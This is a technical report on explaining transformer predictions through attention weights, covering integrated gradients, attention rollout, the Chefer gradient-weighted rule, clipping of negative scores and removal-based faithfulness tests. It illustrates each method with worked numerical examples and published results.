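Averaging the gradient over the whole change, instead of taking it at one end, avoids the problem of a flat endpoint. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call this integrated gradients. For a model F, an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution to input i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the whole input moves in a straight line from the baseline to its actual value. The integral is the average gradient for input i along that line, and the factor in front is how far input i moves.

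The attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), the change in output from the baseline x′ to the input x. This property is called completeness. At each point on the path, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum of each feature's gradient times its difference from the baseline. Integrating this rate along the path gives the total change, by the fundamental theorem of calculus.

Sundararajan and colleagues show why averaging the gradient along a path helps, using a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input attributes none of the output to x. On the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying that average by 2 gives the correct change in output, 1.

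Computers approximate the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points. With a baseline of zero and a single step, taken at the actual input, the sum is gradient times input. For the switch at s = 0.9, one step gives 0.006, two give 1.77, three give 0.74, five give 1.01 and twenty give 1.00. With only a few steps, the estimate can be far too low or far too high. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to get within 5% of the integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. They advise checking that the attributions add up to the change in output and using more steps if they don't.

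Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero equals the removal effect when only one attention weight varies, but generally not when several inputs vary together. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the input of 1, since it is the smaller one along the whole path. Yet setting either input to zero would bring the output to zero, so the input of 3 also has a removal effect of 1, even though it gets no credit.

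When two connections are redundant, both gradients can be zero even though removing both connections would change the output. Suppose two heads each have a weight of 0.8 on the Colosseum, and z is the sum of the two weights, capped at 0.8. Both gradients are zero, and removing either connection has no effect because the other alone keeps z at 0.8. Removing both would lower z by 0.8. Integrated gradients divides this effect equally, giving each connection 0.4.

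These cases show that completeness determines only the total credit. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line as the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike, but they note that averaging over several paths can satisfy the same conditions. One such average would give the inputs 1 and 3 half the credit each, and they call the choice between this split and the straight line's somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* observes that the uniqueness results for integrated gradients fix the path and the class of methods in advance.

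The baseline is another choice. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) notes that black, white, blurred and random images, all common baselines for image models, often lead to inconsistent explanations. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and has an output near zero. Cui and Fan reject the output condition because an object detector still draws boxes on a black image. They would choose the baseline based on the input alone and use the scores to explain the difference between the model's outputs for the image and the baseline.

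### Applying it to attention weights

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, applied integrated gradients to attention weights. Let A be the weights of all the heads in one layer, and A_h those of head h. Their score for each connection in the head is

Attr_h(A) = A_h ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(αA)/∂A_h dα

where ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. The path starts with every weight in the layer at zero, so that no token reads from any other through that layer, and ends at the actual weights. Hao and colleagues used 20 steps. Gradient times attention is the one-step version.

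All the heads in the layer change together along the path, so the layer's scores add up to the effect of deleting its attention, but a single head's scores need not add up to the effect of deleting that head. *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks* (Cui, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) used the same path and number of steps and described the method as simulating the pruning of a specific head. That description is only approximate when the heads interact.

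Hao and colleagues tested the method on BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions. They used a version with 12 layers of 12 heads and trained it further on four classification tasks. One was MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one example that the model classified as a contradiction, the separator token between the two sentences received a lot of attention but little attribution. The highest attribution scores went to connections between "don't" in one sentence and "I know" in the other.

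To check the scores, Hao and colleagues deleted heads in order of attribution or of average attention. Deleting the two heads with the highest attribution in every layer caused an extreme drop in accuracy, while keeping only those two gave nearly 97% accuracy. Ordering by average attention had a weaker effect in both directions. The 97% figure calls for some caution because the unpruned models don't exceed 93% on any class in the paper's later experiments. One possible reason for the high figure is that they computed the scores for the correct label, so the choice of heads already used the answer.

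A pruning experiment compared the method with something close to gradient times attention. Using 200 held-out examples, Hao and colleagues ranked heads in three ways:

- by the largest integrated attribution of any connection in the head, averaged over examples
- by the absolute value of the head's attention weights times the gradients of the loss, also averaged
- by the drop in accuracy after deleting that head alone

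Hao and colleagues then deleted the lowest-ranked heads and measured accuracy. With only 10% of the heads left, accuracy on MNLI was about 60% using the integrated scores and about 40% using the single-gradient method. Random guessing would give about a third. But they describe the two methods overall only as competitive. The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of integration, because the integrated ranking uses the strongest connection and the probability of the correct class, while the single-gradient ranking uses a total over connections and the loss.

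The integrated scores did much better than ranking heads by how much removing each one changed accuracy. Testing heads one at a time is therefore not necessarily the best way to choose which ones to remove together. If two heads are redundant, removing either one can have little effect even when removing both does damage. Accuracy on 200 examples is also a coarse measure, since it changes only in steps of half a percentage point.

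The scores also helped find weaknesses in the model. For an MNLI example labeled as a contradiction, the strongest connections linked "floods" with "ice" and "Iowa" with "Florida". Inserting these words at the same relative positions in other examples changed the model's predictions to contradiction. Hao and colleagues collected such triggers, each shorter than five tokens, from 3,000 inputs. Adding "with" and "math" to the second sentence cut accuracy on MNLI's entailment class from 82.87% to 0.80%. For movie reviews, they excluded obviously emotional words, and the best trigger cut accuracy on positive reviews from 92.79% to 54.95%.

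The attacks are good evidence that the scores can help find words with a large effect on the model. They are weaker evidence that integration in particular is useful, because Hao and colleagues did not compare their triggers with ones chosen by attention weights or by a single gradient.

### Can attention weights vary on their own?

Cui and Fan object that integrated gradients cannot be applied to attention maps alone. A head computes both its attention weights and its value vectors from the feature vectors that enter the layer, so changing the features changes both. Integrating over the weights while holding the value vectors fixed therefore separates quantities that are not independent in the model.

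The attribution that integrated gradients gives an attention weight depends on whether the value it multiplies also varies. Suppose a weight of 0.6 multiplies a value of 4 and contributes 2.4 to the output. If both start at zero and grow together, the weight and the value each receive 1.2. If only the weight varies, it receives the entire 2.4. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (Cui and Fan) requires the baseline for an internal feature to come from running the model on a baseline input. An all-zero attention map doesn't meet this requirement, because softmax weights can't sum to zero for any input.

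*Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) makes a related objection to the experiments of Jain and Wallace, who replaced a model's attention weights with other distributions that gave similar predictions. It argues that an attention distribution is not a "primitive", because detaching the weights from the parts of the model that computed them degrades the model and breaks the link that made attention seem like an explanation.

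A researcher who intervenes on the attention weights can treat them as free variables, regardless of what produced them. If the researcher fixes the value vectors and the residual stream at what the model computed, the rest of the model is an ordinary function of the attention weights, so integrated gradients satisfies completeness for that function. Deleting a connection after the softmax relies on the same assumption.

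Cui and Fan take a similar step when they treat an intermediate feature as the input to the rest of the network. Their case is simpler because the remaining layers receive only that feature, whereas attention weights are only part of what passes through a layer. But they also describe gradient times attention as one-step integrated gradients, and say that it represents each connection's contribution in their linear toy model. If the one-step score is meaningful, it is hard to see why a score computed with more steps along the same path would not be.

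The objection does limit what the scores mean. They estimate how much the output depends on a layer's attention weights, given the value vectors. They don't measure how much of the output each word of the prompt accounts for, since the value vectors depend on those words too. This limit applies equally to gradient times attention and the integrated version. Cui and Fan instead integrate over the features that enter each attention block. They list *Beyond Intuition*, which applies integrated gradients to the last attention map, among the methods they consider flawed.

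### Unnatural states and extra passes

Halfway along Hao and colleagues' path, the attention weights of each reading position sum to 0.5 instead of 1. The attention block then adds half its usual output to a full-strength residual stream, a combination the later layers may never have received in training. The average includes gradients from these states, so it may partly reflect how the model handles unfamiliar activations. Sundararajan and colleagues raise the same concern about tests that alter pixels, where the output may fall simply because the model was not trained on such images.

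Integrating over attention scores instead ensures that every point along the path gives a valid attention pattern. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) does this to explain why a head gives a particular weight to a token. It scales all the scores from zero to their actual values, applies the softmax at each point, and approximates the integral with 64 steps. Scores of zero produce equal weights, so the baseline is even attention rather than no attention.

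For an output, using even attention as the baseline would change what the attributions explain. Suppose the head that gives weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to "Unlike", "Colosseum" and "Louvre" can read only those three words. With even attention, z would be −0.30, compared with 0.17 for the actual weights. The attributions would therefore add up to 0.47, the amount by which z is higher with the actual weights than with even attention.

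Setting a layer's attention to zero doesn't put a standard transformer in a neutral state, because the residual stream still carries the prompt past the layer and other layers still operate. Ouyang, Chen and Epps (2026), in *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection*, argue that this makes scores hard to compare across inputs, because each input has a different baseline output. They say that Hao and colleagues scale one head at a time, whereas the formula scales a whole layer, but their point about the residual stream applies in both cases. The completeness equation still holds, but the scores divide up only the difference that the layer's attention makes, which may be a small part of the output.

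Ouyang and colleagues built a model that uses sensors in eyeglasses to detect when a person switches tasks. They used a single attention head and removed the connection that bypasses it, so setting the attention weights to zero gives the same output for every input. This is feasible for a small purpose-built classifier, but not for explaining an existing language model.

Integration also takes more computation than gradient times attention, which needs only one gradient calculation for all layers. At 20 steps per layer, scoring each of BERT's 12 layers separately by integration takes 240 gradient calculations, and a 32-layer model would need 640. Hao and colleagues report that integration takes about one second for a 128-token sequence on a single graphics processor.

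## Combining scores across heads and layers

Gradient times attention produces a score for every connection, and a large model can have millions of connections. People who use attribution usually want something simpler, such as which words or parts of an image mattered. This requires a further rule for combining the scores, because a position in a deep layer holds information from other tokens as well as its own. Suppose that in layer 1 the position of "is" reads from "Colosseum", and in layer 2 the position of "in" reads from "is". The second connection may have a large score, but much of the information it carries is about the Colosseum.

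In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) measured how this mixing affects attention weights. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They then replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the first layer, the attention weights matched these effects fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.69. The correlation was −0.11 in the third layer and 0.29 in the last.

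### Attention rollout

Their remedy, attention rollout, traces attention back to the input. Let A_l be the attention weights of layer l, averaged over heads and arranged in a matrix with one row per reading position. Rollout mixes this matrix in equal parts with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The identity represents the residual stream, which carries each position's content forward. Rollout then multiplies the layers together:

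rollout = (½A_L + ½I) · … · (½A_2 + ½I) · (½A_1 + ½I)

Matrix multiplication multiplies the weights along each path from a final position back to an input token, then adds the products. Suppose "in" gives 0.8 of its attention to "is" in layer 2, and "is" gives 0.9 to "Colosseum" and 0.1 to itself in layer 1. After halving, the layer-2 connection has a weight of 0.4. Rollout passes 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 back to "Colosseum" and leaves 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22 with "is".

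In the last layer of the verb model, rollout raised the correlation from 0.29 to 0.71. It helped much less in a version of DistilBERT trained on movie reviews, where the correlation with input gradients was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout favors early tokens in models where tokens can't attend to later ones.

Rollout assumes that information combines in proportion to the attention weights, so it leaves out value vectors and MLPs. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as a description of its own propagation rule rather than of how the model's vectors evolve. Rollout also doesn't depend on which output is being explained, so it gives the same map for "Rome" as for "Paris". *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) adds that rollout doesn't distinguish contributions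 that support an output from those that oppose it, so contributions that should cancel may add up to a high score.

### The rule of Chefer, Gur and Wolf

Later the same year, Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, combined rollout with gradients. Their rule, often called GAE, is popular for vision transformers. These models cut an image into patches, treat each patch as a token, and add a class token whose final vector goes to the classifier. For a model with ordinary attention layers, the rule works as follows:

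1. Multiply every attention weight by the gradient of the chosen output with respect to that weight.
2. Set negative products to zero.
3. Average the results over the heads of each layer, giving one matrix Ā_l per layer.
4. Start with R = I and go through the layers from first to last, replacing R with R + Ā_l R each time.
5. Take the row of R that belongs to the class token as the scores of the patches.

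Step 4 is the same as multiplying (I + Ā_L) · … · (I + Ā_1), which is rollout with weighted attention matrices and without the halving.

The first step makes the map depend on the output, which rollout does not do. It also brings in the problems of using a single gradient. If a connection is saturated, its gradient times its attention weight is close to zero, so paths through it get almost no credit when the layers are multiplied together.

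Weighting heads before averaging them is meant to make important heads count for more. But the outputs of a layer's heads add up in the residual stream, so it is more natural to sum their scores than to average them. With 12 heads, averaging makes each layer's scores 12 times smaller than summing would, and the product of two layers' scores 144 times smaller. The ranking within one layer stays the same, but paths through several layers lose weight relative to direct ones.

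Adding the identity assumes that each position's content passes through a layer unchanged, with a weight of 1. In rollout, the attention weights in a row also sum to 1, so the two parts start out equal. Gradient-weighted attention values are much smaller, and Chefer and colleagues describe them as "typically small". In models where one stream of tokens attends to another, such as text to an image, they therefore rescale the accumulated scores in each row to sum to 1 before combining the two streams. They don't do this for ordinary self-attention layers.

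Dropping negative products causes the most serious loss. In the earlier Louvre example, the products were 0.07 for "Unlike", 0.40 for "Colosseum" and −0.30 for "Louvre". The rule sets the last one to zero, so "Louvre", which is evidence for "Paris", gets the same score as an irrelevant word. The remaining scores add up to 0.47, although the logit difference was 0.17.

Because the rule drops negatives before averaging, it can give a positive score to a token that counts against the output overall. Suppose "Louvre" has a product of −0.30 in one head and 0.10 in another. These sum to −0.20, which counts against "Rome", but the rule averages 0 and 0.10 and gives "Louvre" a score of 0.05. The implementation in *WISH* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, instead sums over heads before dropping negatives, so "Louvre" would get zero.

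The result of clipping, like the products, depends on where the value vectors are centered. If the vectors shared a component that lowered every weight gradient in the Louvre example by 1, the product for "Unlike" would fall from 0.07 to −0.63, and clipping would remove it.

The rule needs gradients for the attention weights the model actually used to compute its output. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), it produced no valid maps for 100 images because the software returned a separately computed copy of the attention weights, which had no gradients. *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis* (2026), which applies the rule to images of rocks, replaced each attention module with an explicit computation and checked that no logit changed by more than about 0.00001.

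### Reasons for dropping negative values

Chefer and colleagues introduced the clipping in their earlier method, which multiplied gradients by a different relevance score. They gave little justification for clipping beyond its resemblance to positive relevance. Other methods provide more evidence about its benefits and drawbacks.

Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, use almost the same quantities but don't multiply layers together. They set negative gradients to zero, multiply the gradients by the attention weights, and average over all heads, layers and reading positions. They found that BERT has many attention weights close to zero with negative gradients. The product of each such weight and its gradient is tiny, but there are so many that their sum can outweigh the few large positive products.

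To test this, they kept only the highest-ranked words of each text and masked the rest. With 30% of the words in each IMDB movie review, the model's F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) was 0.949 with clipping and 0.743 without. With 20% of the words in each news article, it was 0.921 with clipping and 0.778 without. With the full texts, it was 0.957 for the reviews and 0.942 for the news articles.

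This is good evidence that clipping helps to find supporting words in these models, though it doesn't show that the negative products were meaningless. Still, if the model were linear, the signed sum would measure each value vector's contribution in a layer exactly, so such a large gap suggests that many negative products don't reflect real opposition. A component shared by the value vectors could be one cause, since it can make the gradients of a whole row negative without favoring any token over another.

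*LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2025) uses the gradient without multiplying it by the attention weight. For each layer, it applies the classifier to the average of that layer's token vectors to get a provisional prediction. It takes the gradient of this prediction with respect to the layer's attention weights, sets negative values to zero, and averages over heads and reading positions. It then averages the results over layers to get the final map.

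In this report's terms, LeGrad measures sensitivity rather than contribution, so it can highlight information the model barely used. It also assumes that a classifier trained on the final layer's vectors gives sensible predictions from earlier layers' vectors. It needs no rule for chaining layers together, because it explains a separate prediction for each layer.

The argument for ignoring attention weights is that some background patches get a lot of attention in every image. *LeGrad* reports near-zero gradients for such patches. Multiplying attention by the gradient also reduces their scores, but not always by enough. If a background patch gets 100 times as much attention as an object patch and its gradient is 20 times smaller, its score is still five times larger.

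Clipping matters less for LeGrad than for Grad-SAM. *LeGrad* tested clipping by removing the lowest-ranked image regions first and measuring how well a large vision transformer stayed accurate. The area under the accuracy curve was 54.5 with clipping, 53.3 when negative gradients counted half, and 52.0 when they counted fully. The paper also justifies clipping by noting that background patches have near-zero gradients, but this only supports using the gradient, because those values stay near zero with or without clipping.

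*DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to models that write text about an image. For each generated word, a head's weight is its largest gradient for any image token minus its largest for any text token, or zero if the text gradient is larger. This removes heads that mostly handle grammar, but also any head that uses the image a little less than the text.

In *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, Cui, Fan and Chen (2026) test whether clipping is necessary. They keep the rest of the Chefer rule and compare three kinds of gradient: positive only, absolute (with the minus signs removed), and complete (with all signs kept).

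Maps made with absolute gradients highlighted recognizable objects and left out the background, whichever class was being explained. This makes sense, since with absolute values, a patch that strongly opposes a class looks the same as one that strongly supports it.

Complete gradients worked well on images with two kinds of objects. In an image with a zebra and an elephant, the map for "zebra" was positive on the zebra and negative on the elephant. The original rule gave the other animal some positive scores, as expected if it drops opposing heads before averaging. In a removal test on 5,000 images, each joined to a picture of a zebra, complete gradients were clearly better than the original rule at identifying patches that counted against the labeled class, and about as good at identifying patches that supported it. The test favored complete gradients because the added zebra gave every image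 a strong competing class.

Complete gradients did poorly on images with only one object. For a picture of a snail, they highlighted where the head meets the shell and missed much of the rest. Cui and colleagues argue that all 1,000 classes then depend on the same region, so no other object draws the negative scores away from it. Adding a second object to the image solved this. Contrasting the logits of two similar classes, such as snail and conch, shows only which details of the object favor each class.

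An example from Cui and colleagues shows why the choice of rival class matters. A vision transformer correctly classified a picture of a bald eagle that the dataset had labeled "kite", another bird of prey. When they contrasted the two classes, the map showed the white head as evidence for "kite". They then found many bald eagles among the training images labeled "kite". The map led them to an error they could verify in the data, which is stronger support for the method than a heatmap that merely looks plausible.

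### A linear model that exposes the multiplication

The methods so far differ in whether they multiply layers or add them. Cui and Fan argue that multiplication makes no sense once the attention weights include a gradient, and that the Chefer rule works because the multiplied terms are usually too small to matter.

Their three-layer linear model has a class token, two patches and one head per layer. The value vectors are the token vectors. Each cell in the table lists the attention a position gives to the class token, patch 1 and patch 2, in that order.

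| Reading position | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| Patch 1 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Patch 2 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 |

The inputs are (0, 0) for the class token, (0.01, 0.02) for patch 1 and (0.03, 0.01) for patch 2. The output is the sum of the two entries in the class token's final vector. Since the model is linear, only the sums of the entries in each input vector matter, and these are 0, 0.03 and 0.04.

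With the residual connections included, the three sums are 0.007, 0.041 and 0.054 after layer 1, and 0.0383, 0.0731 and 0.0806 after layer 2. In layer 3, the class token reads these with weights of 1.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

1.5 × 0.0383 + 0.3 × 0.0731 + 0.2 × 0.0806 = 0.0575 + 0.0219 + 0.0161 = 0.0955

The three terms are the weights of layer 3 multiplied by their gradients. The weighted entries of every layer add up to the output, so each entry is already a contribution to the output, in the same units.

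Cui and Fan consider the case where such a model predicts a length in meters. Each weighted entry is then in meters. Multiplying two layers gives square meters, multiplying three gives cubic meters, and the Chefer rule adds all of these together. Switching to centimeters makes single-layer scores 100 times larger, products of two layers 10,000 times larger, and products of three layers a million times larger, so the most important patch could change even though the model and the image are the same.

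The rule counts later layers twice, because the weight gradient in layer 1 already includes everything those layers do with the information. In the toy model, whatever the class token receives in layer 1 is multiplied by 2.29 on its way to the output, which is the total over all paths through layers 2 and 3. Multiplying the layer-1 score by the scores of those layers counts the same paths again.

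Writing out the product for three layers separates the two kinds of terms:

(Ā_3 + I)(Ā_2 + I)(Ā_1 + I) = I + (Ā_3 + Ā_2 + Ā_1) + (Ā_3Ā_2 + Ā_3Ā_1 + Ā_2Ā_1) + Ā_3Ā_2Ā_1

The identity affects only the class token's score for itself, not the patches' scores. The first bracket adds up single-layer scores, and the later terms multiply layers. The table shows both parts for the class token's row. It also shows each patch's exact contribution, which is how much the output falls when that patch's input is set to zero with the attention weights held fixed.

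| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact contribution | 0.0439 | 0.0516 |
| Sum of single-layer scores | 0.0472 | 0.0496 |
| Terms that multiply layers | 0.0010 | 0.0013 |
| **With inputs 10,000 times larger** | | |
| Exact contribution | 439 | 516 |
| Sum of single-layer scores | 472.5 | 495.8 |
| Terms that multiply layers | 4.8 million | 8.6 million |

With small inputs, the multiplied terms add only 2% to 3% to the scores. With inputs 10,000 times larger, these terms are more than 10,000 times as large as the single-layer scores and thousands of times as large as the output, which is 955. Since the model is linear, scaling the inputs doesn't change the patches' relative importance, so patch 1 accounts for 46% of the output in both cases. But the Chefer rule gives it 49% of the credit with small inputs and 36% with large ones.

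The sum of single-layer scores isn't exact either. It slightly overstates patch 1's contribution because it assigns the score to the position the class token reads from, even when some of the information there came from the other patch. In this linear model, multiplying the plain attention matrices, including the residual connections, and then multiplying by the input values once at the end gives the exact answer. This is gradient times input with the attention weights held constant.

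Cui and Fan acknowledge that the large-input example holds the attention weights fixed. Normalization would also keep the vectors in a real transformer from growing so large. The example shows that the rule can fail in principle, but how often it fails depends on the size of the weighted values in real models.

### Measurements in real models

Cui and Fan applied the rule to 5,000 ImageNet images with a standard vision transformer, ViT-Base. It has 12 layers and 197 tokens, so they had about 2.3 billion weighted values after dropping negatives and averaging over heads. The mean was 0.0000212. Only about 0.2% reached 0.001, and only four values reached 1.

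If every value equaled the mean, the terms that multiply two layers would add about 2% to the single-layer scores. This rough estimate is probably too low for the class token's row. The classifier reads only the class token, so in the last layer all the other rows have gradients of exactly zero and pull down the mean. Cui and Fan's direct comparison is more convincing. They removed patches in the order given by the full rule, then repeated the test using the sum of single-layer scores, and the accuracy curves were nearly identical.

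In this model, the Chefer rule in practice sums the positive products in the class token's row. It is therefore closely related to Grad-SAM, which sums the rows of all positions. It also resembles a baseline in *WISH* that sums positive products over heads and layers, though *WISH* treats that baseline and the Chefer rule as separate methods.

There is less evidence for other models, because Cui and Fan report only the distribution of values for LXMERT and DETR and don't compare the resulting maps. For LXMERT, which answers questions about images, the mean was 0.00018, about nine times as high as for ViT-Base, though no value reached 0.5. For DETR, which detects objects, the mean was only 0.000003, but 1,025 of 26.5 billion values were 1 or more. Such values were about 20 times as common as in ViT-Base, so the multiplied terms may matter for some detections. Short text prompts could also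 behave differently, because the output is divided among far fewer connections than in an image with 197 tokens.

The choice of output z also affects the balance between summed and multiplied terms. If z is a probability already close to 1, all the gradients are small and the multiplied terms nearly vanish, but they count for more if z is a large logit. Two researchers who apply the same rule to the same image but choose different outputs could therefore be using different methods, one close to a plain sum and the other a mixture of sums and products.

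The rule still performs well in removal experiments on vision models, where patches with high scores tend to matter for the prediction. But these results support adding up positive single-layer contributions and provide little support for multiplying them.

When information travels from one patch to a second patch and then to the class token, only the multiplied terms could credit the first patch for that route. If these terms are negligible, the rule credits the second patch and leaves unsolved the original problem of tracing the mixture back to its source. The rule may still work well on images because a patch's vector mostly describes its own location, or because patches mainly exchange information with others on the same object. It is more likely to fail on text. If the position of "in" gets information about the Colosseum from the position of "is", a sum of single-layer scores for "in"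 highlights "is".

Cui and Fan propose a replacement, Cumulative Asset Holdings, which applies integrated gradients to the token vectors entering each attention block and sums each patch's scores across blocks. This avoids the mixed units and reduces the error from relying on a single gradient. They evaluate it only by how closely the integrated gradients at each layer sum to the change in output, and they present the maps as demonstrations. A low error guarantees only that each layer's total is right. The scores in deeper layers still belong to positions that mix information from several patches.

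## Experiments that remove inputs or connections

Most tests of attribution scores remove items, such as words, image patches or attention weights, from highest score to lowest. A ranking is better if the output changes after fewer removals. Some experiments instead start from an empty input and restore the highest-ranked items first.

Suppose a model classifies a movie review as positive or negative. Its single attention layer gives nearly all its weight to four words. The positive logit minus the negative logit, z, is a linear function of that layer's output, with no bias term. The numbers in this example are invented.

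| Word | Attention weight | Weight gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| superb | 0.29 | 1.0 | 0.29 |
| dull | 0.20 | −1.0 | −0.20 |
| masterpiece | 0.01 | 3.0 | 0.03 |

The products add up to 0.17, so the model classifies the review as positive. Removing words in order of attention starts with "film", which leaves 0.12, and then "superb", which leaves −0.17 and flips the decision. The gradient ranking also takes two removals, because it starts with "masterpiece", a word the model barely attends to. The product ranking starts with "superb" and flips the decision after one removal.

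In this model, removing the largest products first always flips the decision in the fewest removals, because the decision flips when the remaining products add up to less than zero. Rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 multiplies the total by a positive number, so it doesn't change the sign. This result isn't guaranteed in models with more classes or with nonlinear layers after the attention, so only experiments can show how well the product works there.

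### Early tests on attention

Jain and Wallace compared rankings without removing items one after another. Their main models were recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and then combined the vectors at all positions in one attention layer. For each word, they computed two quantities: the change in the output when they deleted the word, and the derivative of the output with respect to the input entry that marks which word is present. Since that entry equals 1, this gradient equals gradient times input. They held the attention weights fixed when computing it and used its absolute value.

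They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, while chance would give 50%. Across datasets and classes, the average tau ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and the gradient, and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and deletion.

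In simpler models that process each word separately before the attention layer, the average tau between attention and the gradient was much higher, from 0.48 to 0.84. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the attention weight is a factor in both rankings. With the attention weights fixed, the gradient measure in such a model is the absolute value of gradient times attention, apart from bias terms. The effect of deleting a word also includes the attention weight as a factor.

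In a recurrent network, each word affects the output through the vectors at many positions. Jain and Wallace suspect that this causes the low correlations. If so, their result is evidence against treating the weight on a position as a weight on the word there, but it does not show whether the weight reflects the importance of the vector at that position.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested that narrower claim by removing items at the attention layer itself. They trained classifiers on four datasets, one of questions sorted by topic and three of reviews sorted by rating, with five or ten classes each. Some models attended directly to words, while others attended first to words and then to sentences. Before the attention layer, the models had one of three designs:

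- a recurrent encoder, which mixes information across the whole sequence
- a convolutional encoder, which mixes each item only with its close neighbors
- no encoder

Serrano and Smith removed an item by setting its weight in the final attention layer to zero and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1. They then ran the classification layer again. Without the rescaling, the combined vector would shrink toward zero in a way that never occurred in training.

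The first experiments removed one item at a time. Removing the item with the highest weight nearly always had a larger effect than removing a randomly chosen one, but the difference in effect was often tiny, even when the two weights differed by 0.4. In the recurrent models that attended to sentences, neither removal changed the decision in 84% to 90% of test cases.

Next they removed items in sequence until the decision flipped. They ranked items randomly, by attention weight, by the gradient of the top class's probability with respect to the attention weight, and by the product of the weight and this gradient. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking flipped the decision sooner than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In ten of these models, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking in more than half of all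 test cases. The product often did slightly better than the gradient alone.

The gradients of a probability shrink when the model is confident, but this did little harm here. In these models, everything after the attention layer is linear up to the final softmax, so confidence shrinks all the gradients for one text by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. The shrinkage would be a problem if a researcher compared scores between texts.

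Part of the gradient's advantage probably comes from its sign. An attention ranking can remove strong evidence against the predicted class early, which makes the decision harder to flip. In the example above, removing "dull" would raise z from 0.17 to 0.37 before rescaling. The gradient and product rankings put such items last.

With five or ten classes, ranking by the product no longer always takes the fewest removals. The gradient of the top class's probability compares that class with an average of all its rivals, but the prediction flips when just one rival overtakes it. This may be why the gradient alone sometimes did better.

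In the models without an encoder, attention did at least as well as the gradient, and their product was still often the best of the three. So whether the gradient beats attention depends on the model, while their product does well more consistently. But these experiments cover only a single final attention layer in small classifiers, and Serrano and Smith warn that multi-head attention and lower layers might behave differently.

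### Testing the sign

A ranking can find important items without showing whether they helped or hurt the answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, introduced a test of the sign. It takes the item with the largest absolute score, removes it, and records the change in the probability of the original answer:

ΔC = p(answer, full input) − p(answer, input without the item)

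If the score is positive, ΔC should be positive too, because removing support should make the model less confident. If the score and ΔC have opposite signs, the case counts as a violation.

Liu and colleagues applied the test to nine scoring methods on nine datasets covering sentiment, topics, paraphrases, inference, and questions about text and images. They averaged the results over three ways to remove an item: cutting it out, zeroing the attention to it, and replacing it with a mask token or, for an image region, a vector of zeros. The table gives the average violation rates for some of the methods. VisualBERT and LXMERT are transformers that answer questions about images.

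| Scoring method | Simpler attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Attention weight | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Gradient times input | 12.1% | 50.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Gradient times attention | 6.9% | 28.7% |
| Chefer rule | not applicable | 21.2% |

Multiplying attention by its gradient cut the violation rate by more than three quarters in the simpler models but by only about a third in the transformers, where raw attention was barely better than random. For transformers, Liu and colleagues computed both scores from the last attention layer alone. The Chefer rule, which combines gradient times attention across layers, did better. It drops negative products, so it can never identify an item as opposing the answer. Its low violation rate means that its top item usually supports the answer.

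Liu and colleagues used an ablation to separate the benefit of choosing a better item from the benefit of getting its sign right. They multiplied the attention weight by only the gradient's sign in one test and by only its absolute value in another.

| Score | Yelp (reviews) | AG News (topics) | VQA 2.0 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight times sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
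| Weight times size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight times gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Multiplying attention by the gradient's sign does not change the top item, so all of the improvement in the second row comes from the sign. Multiplying by the gradient's size gives only positive scores, so the improvement in the third row comes from picking a different top item. The size helps about as much as the sign on two of the datasets and considerably more on AG News, although Liu and colleagues emphasize the sign.

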